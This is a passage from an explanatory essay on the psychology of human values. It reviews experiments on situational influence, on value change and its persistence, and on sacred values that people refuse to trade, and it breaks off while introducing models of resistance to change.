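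Much of the debate concerns the evidence for the second premise. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Isen and Levin (1972) found that 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, while only one of 25 others did. That study was very small, though, and Blevins and Murphy found no such effect when they repeated it two years later.

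Situationists also cite research from the 1920s in which Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. Children's honesty in one kind of test correlated at only about 0.2 with their honesty in another. Doris accepts that people can have "local" traits, such as being honest in exams but not about money, and that these may last for years. Harman doubts there is good evidence for character traits at all.

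The argument is about traits, and it applies to values only if we assume that people who hold a value firmly will act on it in most situations that call for it. The experiments cast doubt on whether values affect what people do, which is only one half of a value's strength. They don't show that the students who hurried past had stopped valuing compassion, or that they would have rated it lower that evening.

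One reply is that behaviour in a strong situation is weak evidence about a person's values. This is convincing when an authority is giving orders, but less so for the theology students, who were only a few minutes late. Still, they believed someone was waiting for them, and Darley and Batson suggested that some were torn between helping the man and helping the experimenter. A student who hurried on may have been acting on a different value, such as keeping a promise.

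Another reply, which the psychologist Seymour Epstein developed, is that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single question is a poor measure of knowledge. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at *r*, we can calculate how closely a person's average over *k* occasions should match their average over another *k*:

correlation between averages = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.2, roughly its value for the schoolchildren, the averages over 10 occasions correlate at 0.71, and those over 40 occasions at 0.91. So people can be inconsistent from one act to the next and still differ reliably from one another over a month. The same may be true of value states. A person's concern for others might rise and fall from hour to hour while their weekly average hardly changes.

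Doris replies that an average doesn't tell us what someone will do on a particular occasion. This matters when one act has serious consequences. An employer who wants few lies over a year can rely on averages, but one who gives an employee sole access to the pension fund can't. Both sides can be right, since the averages show that people differ in how often they act on a value, but the low correlations mean that these differences predict any single act poorly.

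Doris illustrates the practical lesson with someone whose spouse is away and who is invited to dinner by a colleague they have long flirted with. If they value fidelity, they would do better to decline than to trust themselves to resist temptation after drinking wine. Their value may be too weak to determine what they do at the end of the evening, but still strong enough for them to decline the invitation that afternoon.

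## Can outside influence change a value, and does the change last?

A half-hour experiment can change how people rate a value, but few experimenters have checked weeks later whether the change was still there, so it is much less certain that such changes last. Even an immediate rise in a rating is hard to interpret. If Joanna filled in a questionnaire beside the notice in the hotel, the notice might raise her rating of the environment by bringing it to mind, without making it any more important to her.

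### An automatic route and an effortful one

According to Bardi and Goodwin, values normally stay the same because they are central schemas, the mental frameworks through which people interpret what happens to them. People remember events that fit a schema better than events that don't, and they reinterpret the ones that don't fit. Change therefore usually starts with something outside the person. It can follow an automatic route, in which the surroundings bring a value to mind without the person noticing, or an effortful route, in which something makes the person think about a value and reconsider how much it matters.

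Both could have happened to Paul in the dishonest office. Suppose he arrived caring only moderately about achievement. A sales leaderboard hangs opposite his desk, and a bell rings whenever someone closes a deal. Each ring makes him a little more likely to see the next call as a chance to win. Bardi and Goodwin expect little resistance to this kind of influence, since nobody has asked him to change his mind and he has nothing to argue against. If he left after a day, the effect would probably wear off. After months, seeing calls this way could become a habit that he keeps outside the office.

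The effortful route might begin with Paul's manager telling him over lunch that ambition is nothing to be ashamed of. Paul thinks about it that evening and may agree, but he may also resist because he can see what the manager wants. Even if he agrees, one conversation will seldom change him for good, because he will soon stop thinking about it and go back to his old habits. The change is more likely to last if he keeps hearing the same argument. It could also last if he thinks the argument through once in depth, relates it to his career and family, and remembers his conclusion the next time the question comes up.

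Bardi and Goodwin list five processes, which they call facilitators, that can start a change on one or both routes.

| Facilitator | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | Something brings the value to mind | Chinese participants who were fluent in English gave individualistic values higher priority when the questionnaire was in English |
| Adaptation | People adjust to what new circumstances reward or allow | Employees whose jobs required self-direction had become more self-directed in outlook ten years later |
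| Identification | People take on the values of a group they feel part of | New employees' values changed as they spent time with mentors |
| Consistency maintenance | People change a value that conflicts with their self-image or behaviour | Someone who has to write an essay praising a value decides that they hold it |
| Direct persuasion | Someone argues for or against the value | A school or employer runs a programme to promote it |

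People tend to adapt to their circumstances by caring less about values they have no chance to pursue. Security is an exception, because it becomes more important to people when they lack it. A boring job might therefore weaken someone's taste for novelty, while a dangerous one would strengthen their concern for safety.

Bardi and Goodwin expect direct persuasion to meet the most resistance, because values are central to how people see themselves. They think it works best when a person has no strong opinion about a value, or when it strengthens a value the person already finds important. If so, the manager would find it easier to make Paul care more about success than to make him care less about honesty.

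The model is plausible, but much of its support comes from studies of only one part of the process. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments that tried to change people's values as Schwartz defines them, and concludes that the psychological mechanisms behind temporary and lasting change remain unclear.

### Values that nobody has asked people to defend

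The psychologist Andy Luttrell begins the podcast episode *Values with Greg Maio* by saying that he values authenticity. He says he admires people more when they present themselves authentically, but wonders why he cares. Many people would have the same trouble with honesty or equality. They are sure these things matter but have rarely had to say why.

Maio and Olson proposed that values are often truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a culture shares and hardly anyone questions. People learn them without argument and rarely meet anyone who disagrees, so they never need to collect reasons for them. If this is right, asking people to justify their values should change how they rate them, because they will have to come up with reasons on the spot and may find those reasons stronger or weaker than they had assumed.

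In the first of three experiments, some of the 77 students listed their reasons for considering certain values important or unimportant, while others listed reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. Those who analysed their values changed their ratings more. They might have done so because they lacked arguments for the values, or simply because thinking hard about anything can change how people rate it. In the second experiment, Maio and Olson gave some of the 138 students arguments about the values. Analysing reasons changed the ratings only of students who had not received any. This is good evidence that people lack arguments for their values, at least for the values tested, which concerned the welfare of others.

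The direction of the change is less clear. Russo and colleagues say that reasoning made these values more important to the students, but in their own summary, Maio and Olson say only that the values changed. A truism should be able to move either way, since a student may rate equality lower after finding no good reason for it or higher after finding three.

The third experiment, with 144 students, found that among those who readily adapt their behaviour to the company they are in, ratings given after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well than ratings given before it. These students' considered answers were apparently a worse guide to what they thought than their initial answers, which is a problem for researchers who interview people about their values.

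In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (2001), Maio, Olson and colleagues found that people acted on a value more when they had thought about reasons for it than when they had only been reminded of it. Asking Nora why honesty matters might therefore do more to keep her telling customers the truth than putting up a poster about it.

### Practising a defence

A value with few arguments behind it should be easy to attack. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire suggested that facing a weak attack they can defeat could protect people against later persuasion, much as a vaccine protects them against disease. Bernard and colleagues applied this idea, known as inoculation, to the value of equality.

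In an experiment with 75 students, some wrote arguments supporting equality, others responded to arguments against it, and a third group prepared no defence. All then read an essay attacking equality. Afterwards, students who had prepared either kind of defence rated equality about 0.57 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't.

The second experiment, with 70 students, compared writing one's own defence with reading the researchers' list of reasons for and against equality. Each task helped students resist the essay, and those who did both resisted it best. Across the two experiments, students who had prepared a defence came up with more counterarguments to the essay, which explained at least part of their resistance.

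Thinking about reasons unsettled a value in Maio and Olson's experiments and protected it in Bernard and colleagues', but the researchers measured different things. Maio and Olson measured what happened while people were working out their reasons, perhaps for the first time, and Bernard and colleagues measured what happened when somebody attacked the value afterwards. A parent who asks a teenager why honesty matters may therefore make the teenager less sure at dinner but harder to talk out of it at school the next day. How long the protection lasts is unknown, because the second experiment ran for a few days at most.

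Attacks can also make people less sure of a value without making them favour it less. Russo and colleagues describe an experiment by Blankenship and Wegener in which 57 students recalled a time when they had felt either confident or doubtful about freedom. Those who recalled doubt were less confident in the value afterwards, but they favoured it as much as the others did. A questionnaire about importance would not have shown this difference, yet a value that someone has begun to doubt may be easier to change later.

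### Showing people an unflattering ranking

Rokeach's method of self-confrontation relies on people's wish to think well of themselves. In its best-known form, students ranked a list of values and then saw how other students had ranked them. Rokeach pointed out that students tended to rank freedom far above equality. He suggested that they cared about their own freedom but not other people's, and added that the gap between freedom and equality was largest among opponents of civil rights. A student who had the same ranking but thought of herself as fair could feel better about herself by moving equality up.

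Researchers have reported unusually lasting changes in values from self-confrontation experiments. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, note changes that lasted over six months, and Charles Hollen's Michigan State University thesis cites work by Rokeach in which they lasted a year or more. In Hollen's own experiment, a persuasive message raised the rank participants gave to "a world of beauty". A month later, the increase had grown slightly among those who took the test again. But only some participants did, and probably few people have firm views on the importance of a beautiful world.

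One result doesn't fit Rokeach's explanation well. According to Bardi and Goodwin, participants changed their values by about the same amount regardless of whether they thought the information was valid or whether they accepted the unflattering interpretation. They conclude that the method must also start some automatic process. But a student who disbelieves the lecture may rank equality higher because they have guessed that the lecturer wants them to.

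In *The great American values test*, Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube tried the method on the public. In February 1979, the three network stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State all broadcast the same half-hour programme at the same time. The nearby city of Yakima did not receive it and served as a comparison. The presenters told viewers how Americans ranked various values and encouraged them to reconsider their own rankings of freedom, equality and a world of beauty.

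Viewers ranked the targeted values higher afterwards. Some weeks later, organisations working for related causes wrote to residents asking for money, and people who had watched the programme without interruption gave more than others. The donations are better evidence than the rankings, since the residents had no reason to connect the letters with the programme. However, people chose whether to watch and how closely, and those who watched the full half hour on equality may already have been more generous.

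### A half-hour exercise in caring about others

Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, combined several ways of encouraging value change in one session to make benevolence more important to people. Students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us realise, ticked off kind acts they had done, described a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel that helping others is important. A control group did similar exercises about personality. In all, 142 undergraduates took part in three experiments.

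The table shows the results alongside those of three other studies that Russo and colleagues reviewed. The figures are in standard deviations.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Change in importance | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arieli and colleagues, first experiment | 36 students | Exercises about helping others | Up 0.53 | None |
| Arieli and colleagues, third experiment | 58 students | The same exercises | Up 0.43 | Four weeks |
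| Döring and Hillbrink | 154 teenagers | Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | Universalism up 0.40, conservation down 0.53 | None |
| Ye and Ng | 179 students in China | Looked at ten pictures of Western or Chinese culture | Self-focused values up 0.40 after Western pictures, socially focused values up 0.43 after Chinese ones | None |
| Hirose | Participants in Japan | Imagined how it would feel to live up to each value | Up at first | After three months, three values were still up |

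The figures in the first two rows come from different people, so comparing them can't show that four-fifths of the effect survived for a month. The third experiment did not measure benevolence straight after the session, so it can't show how much of the effect had faded. The estimate is also imprecise because each group had only 29 students.

In the second experiment, students who had done the exercises were also more likely to help, by 0.64 standard deviations. *What the world needs now* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 116 adolescents and young adults watched an uplifting video, did kind things for others, and reflected on how these acts related to their values. They behaved more helpfully than they had a month earlier, before the programme, and reported more empathy. The study measured behaviour and related qualities such as empathy, so it doesn't show whether benevolence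 had become a higher priority for them.

Hirose's experiment had the longest follow-up in the review. Protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still more important to participants after three months. Russo and colleagues suggest that political debate in Japan at the time may have reinforced the last two. The lasting increases could also be due to chance, since a few values will probably stay higher at random when an experiment tests many.

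Russo and colleagues go too far in calling adaptation the most effective facilitator of value change. Their reason is that the largest effects came from an experiment in which people lived in a sealed space-station simulator for 180 days. But the experiment had four participants and no control group, so it can't show that confinement changes people's values, let alone that adaptation works better than persuasion.

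### Did the value change, or only the answer?

A student who has just spent half an hour reading, remembering and writing about kindness might rate helping people as more important even if her values haven't changed. She can easily guess which answer the experimenter hopes for, and a low rating would contradict her own essay. Psychologists call the influence of such guesses a demand effect. The control group in Arieli and colleagues' experiments doesn't remove this effect, because those students had no reason to think that anyone wanted them to value kindness.

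As a precaution, the researchers used different questionnaires before and after the exercises in the first experiment, so students couldn't copy or adjust their earlier answers. A stronger test would have another researcher measure the students' values weeks later in an apparently unrelated study.

Personality research is another reason for caution. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* covers 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatment, in which traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks. If half an hour of writing changes a value by 0.53 standard deviations, it has a larger effect than months of therapy have on a trait. Values may be easier to change than traits, but it seems more likely that part of the 0.53 is temporary or comes from participants trying to please the researchers.

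Of the 25 experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, 14 targeted only self-transcendence values, such as benevolence and equality, which most people already approve of. Far fewer tried to make people care more about power or less about their families. The results may therefore be better evidence about encouraging popular values than about overcoming resistance.

Most participants were also university students, whose values may be easier to change than those of middle-aged people. Visser and Krosnick's surveys found this age difference for political attitudes. Seven of the 25 experiments measured values only after the intervention. The review included only published, peer-reviewed articles, so failed attempts to change values may be missing.

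Pop and David estimate that interventions changed self-transcendence and self-enhancement values by about 0.5 standard deviations. But these averages come from only six samples for self-transcendence and three for self-enhancement, and they probably ignore the direction of the changes. In 2026, Pop and David were still calling for replications, and for follow-ups to measure how long people keep their new priorities before returning to the old ones.

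### How a change spreads through the value system

If the office makes Paul more ambitious, he may come to value honesty less, even if nobody mentions honesty. Maio and colleagues tested this kind of side effect with 175 students at Cardiff University. The students ranked 16 values and then saw what they believed was their fellow students' average ranking. The researchers had invented this ranking, and for each experimental group they put values from a different region of Schwartz's circle at the top. Students in these groups read a flattering account of people with those values and explained in writing why their peers held them. A control group memorised terms from a passage about memory.

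Everyone then ranked 16 values that had not appeared on the first list. Students in one group, for example, had read that their peers prized ambition and social power, and now ranked wealth and authority against honesty and forgiveness. The table shows how many places, on average, each region's values rose or fell between the two lists.

| Region promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
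|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control group) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In each experimental group, the promoted region rose by more than two places and the opposite region fell by about as much. The other two regions hardly moved.

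The losses fell almost entirely on self-enhancement values, which the ranking format alone can't explain. If the four self-transcendence values rise by an average of 2.34 places, the other twelve must fall by an average of 0.78, but those losses should have been spread over all three remaining regions. The invented rankings didn't show this pattern either, since they placed self-enhancement, the opposite region, no lower on average than the other two.

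The results also make a simple demand effect less likely. Only nine students suspected the study was about value change, and the researchers excluded them. Students also moved towards ambition and power as readily as towards equality and loyalty, so they weren't just trying to look virtuous. They may have wanted to fit in with their peers, though. The researchers also measured their values only once after the feedback, in the same session.

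Maio and colleagues looked for the same pattern in behaviour. They asked 112 students to sort words, which included achievement values for some students and benevolence values for others. Those who sorted achievement words then found more hidden words in a puzzle (a difference of 1.25 standard deviations) and offered less of their time to help the experimenter (1.58 standard deviations) than those who sorted benevolence words. Effects that large from sorting a few words are surprising, and the poor record of priming experiments from this period makes a replication especially important.

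### How the old values can return

The links between values may also help to undo a change. Suppose an essay persuades Nora that honesty matters less than she thought, but she still cares just as much about being helpful. A customer calls to ask whether a cot will arrive before her baby is born. Nora can help only by telling the truth, so her concern for the customer gives her a reason to be honest again. After a few such calls, the essay may have little effect on her.

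This would fit Bardi and Goodwin's view that change is temporary by default, because people keep interpreting most events through their old priorities. It also suggests that a change should last longer if neighbouring values have changed too. Neighbouring values did change in the Cardiff experiment, but Maio and colleagues say it is not yet known how long these wider effects last.

Bardi and Goodwin suggest thinking of a person's values as varying around a personal average, much as in Kiley and Vaisey's model of settled dispositions. To find out whether an intervention has moved that average, researchers need to measure the value before it, just after it and again some time later.

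Two of the experiments described here had such a schedule, and their results differ. Most of the increases in Hirose's experiment had disappeared after three months. The increase in Hollen's lasted, but Hollen checked only one month later. The difference could come from the interval, the method or the values involved, and two experiments aren't enough to tell which.

Influence that continues for decades may have a stronger effect on values. Bardi and Goodwin describe a study of Eastern Europeans in the first years after communism. The effects of the old regimes on values were clear among teachers but much weaker among students, who had lived under them for less time. Steinert reports that Schwartz and colleagues found no significant effect of the political changes on people's values even five or six years after the regimes fell. The teachers' values may have differed from the students' for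 other reasons. But if the regimes did shape the teachers' values, the effect lasted for years after the regimes fell, despite the new political conditions.

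## Why do some people refuse to trade a value at any price?

Suppose Nora's manager offers her £50 for every customer she misleads about a delivery date. She refuses, so he raises the offer to £5,000. If honesty were just one of many things she wanted, the larger sum should tempt her more, but it may only make her angrier. Psychologists call a value protected, or sacred, if its holder says that nobody should trade it for any amount of other goods. They disagree about how seriously to take such statements.

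### The signs of a protected value

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposes that protected values, which people refuse to trade at any price, come from rules about what a person may do. People who hold them care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. The table lists five signs of a protected value, with the example of someone who would never accept cutting down ancient forests.

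| Sign | What the person might say |
|---|---|
| Insensitivity to quantity | "Cutting down a small forest is as wrong as cutting down a large one." |
| Agent relativity | "I won't buy shares in a logging company, even if it makes no difference to any tree." |
| Moral obligation | "Protecting forests is a duty, whatever people happen to want." |
| Anger | "How dare you ask what I'd take for it?" |
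| Denial | "Nobody really has to choose between forests and jobs." |

A protected value, one that a person refuses to trade at any price, is impossible to live by if taken literally. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that if forests had infinite value, they would outweigh everything else, yet nobody can spend all their resources on one thing. Someone with two such values could not choose between them. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite value is a coherent idea. So people who say they would never trade a value must either mean something narrower or not fully mean it.

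### When considering the price is already wrong

If someone asked a parent how much money their child was worth to them, the parent would probably find the question insulting, not just difficult. Fiske and Tetlock argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* that such questions offend because they apply market rules to a relationship that has other rules. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) add in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that refusing to name a price is part of being a parent, a friend or a citizen. In their phrase, "To compare is to destroy," so a parent who worked out a figure would be failing as a parent even if they then turned the money down.

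If this is right, people should condemn someone for merely considering such an exchange, and condemn them more the longer they consider it. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by having 228 people read a story about a hospital director. In one version, the director could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on other things the hospital needed. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. In the other version, the director had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. This is a tragic trade-off because it sets one sacred value against another. The table shows readers' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

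| The director's choice | Decided quickly and easily | Decided after long, difficult thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

A director who saved a child after long thought provoked more than twice as much outrage as one who saved the child immediately. When the director had to choose between the lives of two children, long thought reduced the outrage.

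A simpler explanation may be that readers took the hesitation as a sign that the director nearly let Johnny die and might let the next child die. If so, they were judging his character from the evidence and didn't need to believe that comparing is wrong in itself.

Tetlock and colleagues also predicted that people would feel tainted by thinking about a taboo trade and try to make up for it. In another experiment, students read a list of things that someone might buy or sell, such as votes and human organs. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were about one point more willing, on a seven-point scale, to campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they had read the list first. But the researchers accept that the list may just have alerted them to a political threat. Libertarian students hardly objected to any of the sales, so what counts as taboo depends on the group a person belongs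 to.

### Land, money and apologies

The strongest evidence that offers of money can backfire comes from surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, reported in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007). Everyone surveyed opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed respondents as moral absolutists if they also rejected any trade-off, however great the benefit to their people. Absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees.

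The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consider a hypothetical peace deal with the compromise alone, the compromise with an added benefit, or the compromise with a symbolic concession from the other side. They wrote two sets of deals for each group, and the table shows one set per group.

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
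| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees may settle only in the Palestinian state | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

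The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among the settlers and students who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists in all three groups. Distrust can't easily explain the increase, since a promise that nobody believes should make a deal no better or worse.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that students reacted with intense anger and disgust, and cut by three quarters the odds that settlers strongly supported a violent response, even though participants did not think the concessions made peace any more likely. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel was taking in no refugees anyway, so the Palestinians' concession had no practical effect.

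The two kinds of people do not always react differently. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, mention that material incentives over the right of return had backfired even among people who did not call it sacred. They also list similar backfires in Iran, Indonesia and India, though mostly from the same circle of researchers. The surveys measured anger and support for violence, so they don't show whether a symbolic concession would get anyone to accept a deal, or whether an offer of money makes people hold the value more firmly.

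### Selling a signature

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered 43 American adults real money to sign statements they had rejected. Participants first chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs, on topics ranging from whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi to whether they would kill an innocent person. They could then name a price between $1 and $100 for signing the opposite statement, or refuse to sell. If a dice roll exceeded their price, they had to sign, and the amount rolled counted towards their pay.

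On average, participants put 59 per cent of their statements up for sale. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell, and few named a price near the $100 limit. Berns and colleagues infer that a higher limit would have made little difference.

But the stakes were lower than they seem, because participants received the average over all 62 statements. Refusing to sell one statement cost them about 80 cents in expectation and at most $1.61. Signing also didn't commit them to anything. The auction shows that people will give up a little money to avoid signing something they reject, but it can't show what they would do for a life-changing sum.

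Six to fourteen months later, 28 participants chose again. They made the same choice for 96 per cent of the statements they had refused to sell, significantly more often than for the others. This suggests that values people won't trade also last longer. However, hardly anyone changes their mind about killing innocent people, whatever their attitude to trade-offs, so the topics probably explain some of the difference.

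### What brain scans add

Thirty-two of the participants read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about the auction. When they read statements on topics where they later refused to sell, they showed more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to moral judgment, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to recalling rules. Parts of the parietal cortex linked to weighing costs and benefits were more active for topics where participants later sold. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules.

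The scans support this but can't establish it. The prefrontal area also helps with language, so its activity doesn't prove that anyone was recalling a rule. The researchers checked that the length of the statements, their wording and whether they concerned something illegal could not explain the results. But nobody was offered money during the scans, so they don't show what happens when someone is tempted. Even if people do recall a rule, it may have exceptions. Drivers know they must stop at a red light, but most would drive through one to let an ambulance pass.

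More recent scans fit this picture only partly. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, researchers scanned supporters of an Al Qaeda associate while they rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, reports that the inferior frontal cortex was less active for sacred values than for other values. Berns and colleagues had found more activity in an area in the same part of the brain. The very different tasks may explain the discrepancy. The review also warns that the researchers chose participants for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to most people.

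### Do other people's opinions matter less?

Sheikh and colleagues asked 1,200 Palestinian adults to rank eight values, including sovereignty over the borders and airspace of a future state. Before the ranking, some participants read either that Palestinians felt strongly about this sovereignty or that Israelis opposed it, while a control group thought about the conflict in general.

In the control group, people who did not consider sovereignty sacred ranked it 1.93 places below the average of the other values. The gap was 0.97 places after the reminder of Palestinian support and 0.59 after the reminder of Israeli opposition. Among people who considered sovereignty sacred, the gap was 0.97 places in the control group and hardly smaller after the two reminders, at 0.91 and 0.84 respectively. Sheikh and colleagues conclude that sacred values are relatively immune to social influence.

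The evidence for this is weak. Since 84 per cent of people considered sovereignty sacred, only about 40 in each group of 240 did not. Among these, reminders about a different issue, the right of return, raised sovereignty's rank by nearly as much. Perhaps the control group ranked it unusually low by chance. Both reminders also raised its rank, so the study doesn't show whether people would resist pressure to care less about it.

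The survey shows that a sacred value need not be especially important. In the control group, people ranked their sacred values an average of only half a place above their other values.

*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports an experiment in which participants made choices about the environment. Describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses changed the choices of people with few protected values, but not of those with strong ones.

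### When people give way

Baron and Leshner tested how easily people would give up such refusals. In their first experiment, they asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an ancient forest. The students called 57 per cent of the actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When an interviewer asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each action, they could do so about half the time, but they withdrew only about 10 per cent of their refusals.

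A later experiment compared values that participants had reconsidered in this way with values they had not. The share they called protected fell from 48 to 34 per cent among the reconsidered values and stayed the same among the others. Apparently people did not look for exceptions until someone asked them to. This resembles Maio and Olson's finding that people have rarely thought about the reasons for their values.

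About three-fifths of the exceptions people found to their protected values involved trading like for like, such as letting one species die out to save several others. These exceptions are consistent with the values being protected, because a rule against trading species for money needn't forbid sacrificing one species to save others.

Two other experiments are harder to reconcile with an absolute rule. In one, people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. Those who said they would accept the wheat only if it caused no harm at all still approved it 43 per cent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. In the other, people were more willing to accept harm to a protected value when the amount of harm was smaller, although insensitivity to quantity is supposed to be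 a sign of such values.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. People who first said which values were protected later accepted harm to those values in 18 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for people who judged the cases first. Declaring a value absolute may therefore make people treat it as more absolute, at least for the next few minutes.

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". This seems too sweeping, because most of the values survived the challenge. Their participants were also mostly students answering questions about dolphins and lead pipes, whereas the settlers were being asked to give up land where many of them lived.

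### Rules without a price, or declarations?

Baron and Leshner's results show that the size and probability of a violation both matter, so protected values are not rules without exceptions. They are also more than declarations, because a better offer made the absolutists in Ginges and colleagues' surveys angrier, when it should have softened them at least a little if they were only declaring a position.

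The evidence better fits a third possibility, that people have rules about which exchanges are acceptable. Such a rule can forbid selling a child's life for any sum while allowing a parent to cross a busy road with the child to collect a parcel. It can also forbid making a concession for money but allow making one in return for a concession of the same kind. If Nora has such a rule, she would still refuse if her manager raised his offer to £50,000, but an appeal to her colleagues' jobs might persuade her.

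How strictly people apply a rule also depends on how the choice is presented. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected how much they approved of a harmful decision when they judged it by itself. When they saw both options together, the total harm affected their approval instead. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reports a similar contrast. People with protected values were less sensitive to quantity than others when tested with one method, but more sensitive when tested with another. The greater sensitivity makes sense if they care more than others about forests, for example, and so have more reason to mind how many are lost.

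People still refuse some exchanges of one sacred value for another. Sheikh and colleagues asked 555 Palestinian adolescents to imagine that, during an Israeli invasion, they could leave on a pilgrimage to Mecca instead of staying to resist. Among those who held all three core issues of the conflict sacred, 75 per cent would not consider going, compared with 61 per cent of the others.

### How a value becomes protected

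Almost anything can become sacred. In *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012) give the example of salt, which Gandhi made sacred in the campaign against British rule. They suggest that a group makes something sacred by including it in rituals, especially when the group feels threatened.

The evidence that religion leads people to treat more values as sacred is suggestive but thin. Among 334 Americans, those who prayed and attended worship more often held more sacred values, including ones unrelated to religion, but the correlation was only 0.10. In a second study, of 56 people, those who answered questions about religion first then called more of their values sacred (15.9 against 13.5 on average). The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone.

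The third study followed about 600 young Palestinians for five years. Those who took part in more religious ritual were more likely to hold East Jerusalem and the right of return sacred, especially if they felt that Palestinians were in danger. The study did not find this pattern for the refusal to recognise Israel. Families or neighbourhoods that encourage prayer may also teach children that these issues are not negotiable, so the ritual itself may not be the cause.

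Identity may also matter. According to Atran (2017), people are most willing to make extreme sacrifices for a sacred value when it has become part of their group identity. This could help explain why offers of money backfire, since an offer to buy such a value may sound like an offer to buy their loyalty.

### Can a protected value become negotiable again?

Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues say nobody yet knows how values lose their sacredness. Baron and Leshner found that asking people for counterexamples removes some protection against trade-offs within minutes, but they did not check whether it returned.

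There is better evidence on how to make a particular trade-off acceptable. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. The hospital director might say that the million dollars would buy equipment to save other children. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, similarly argues that a taboo against using a weapon can stop restraining leaders when it conflicts with another norm.

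*Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) recommends symbolic concessions that acknowledge the other side's core concerns. Ginges and colleagues quote two public figures who said in 2006 that such a gesture would matter to them. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Israel felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Each man named something other than money that might persuade his side to negotiate, without offering to stop holding the value sacred.

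## How can resistance to change be modelled, in one person and in a society?

Suppose Paul leaves the dishonest office after a month in which honesty fell from first to fourth among his values. Whether it rises again depends on why it had resisted change. He may change slowly in whatever direction people push him, he may stay attached to the value he arrived with, or his other judgments may keep honesty ranked high until the pressure becomes too great. We might call all three firmness, but mathematical models of them give different predictions for the weeks after he leaves.

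Researchers developed most of these models for opinions and attitudes, so applying them to a value such as honesty is an extrapolation. Paul's numbers below are only illustrations.

### Slow adjustment

Let *x* be the importance Paul gives honesty, on a scale from 0 to 1. He starts at 0.9, while his colleagues behave as if honesty rated 0.1. In the simplest model, he moves a fixed fraction *a* of the way towards their level *u* every working day:

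*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *a*)*x*(*t*) + *au*

If *a* is 0.1, he is at 0.82 after one day (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and at 0.75 after two. The gap between him and his colleagues shrinks by a tenth each day, so on day *t*:

*x*(*t*) = *u* + (*x*(0) − *u*)(1 − *a*)<sup>*t*</sup>

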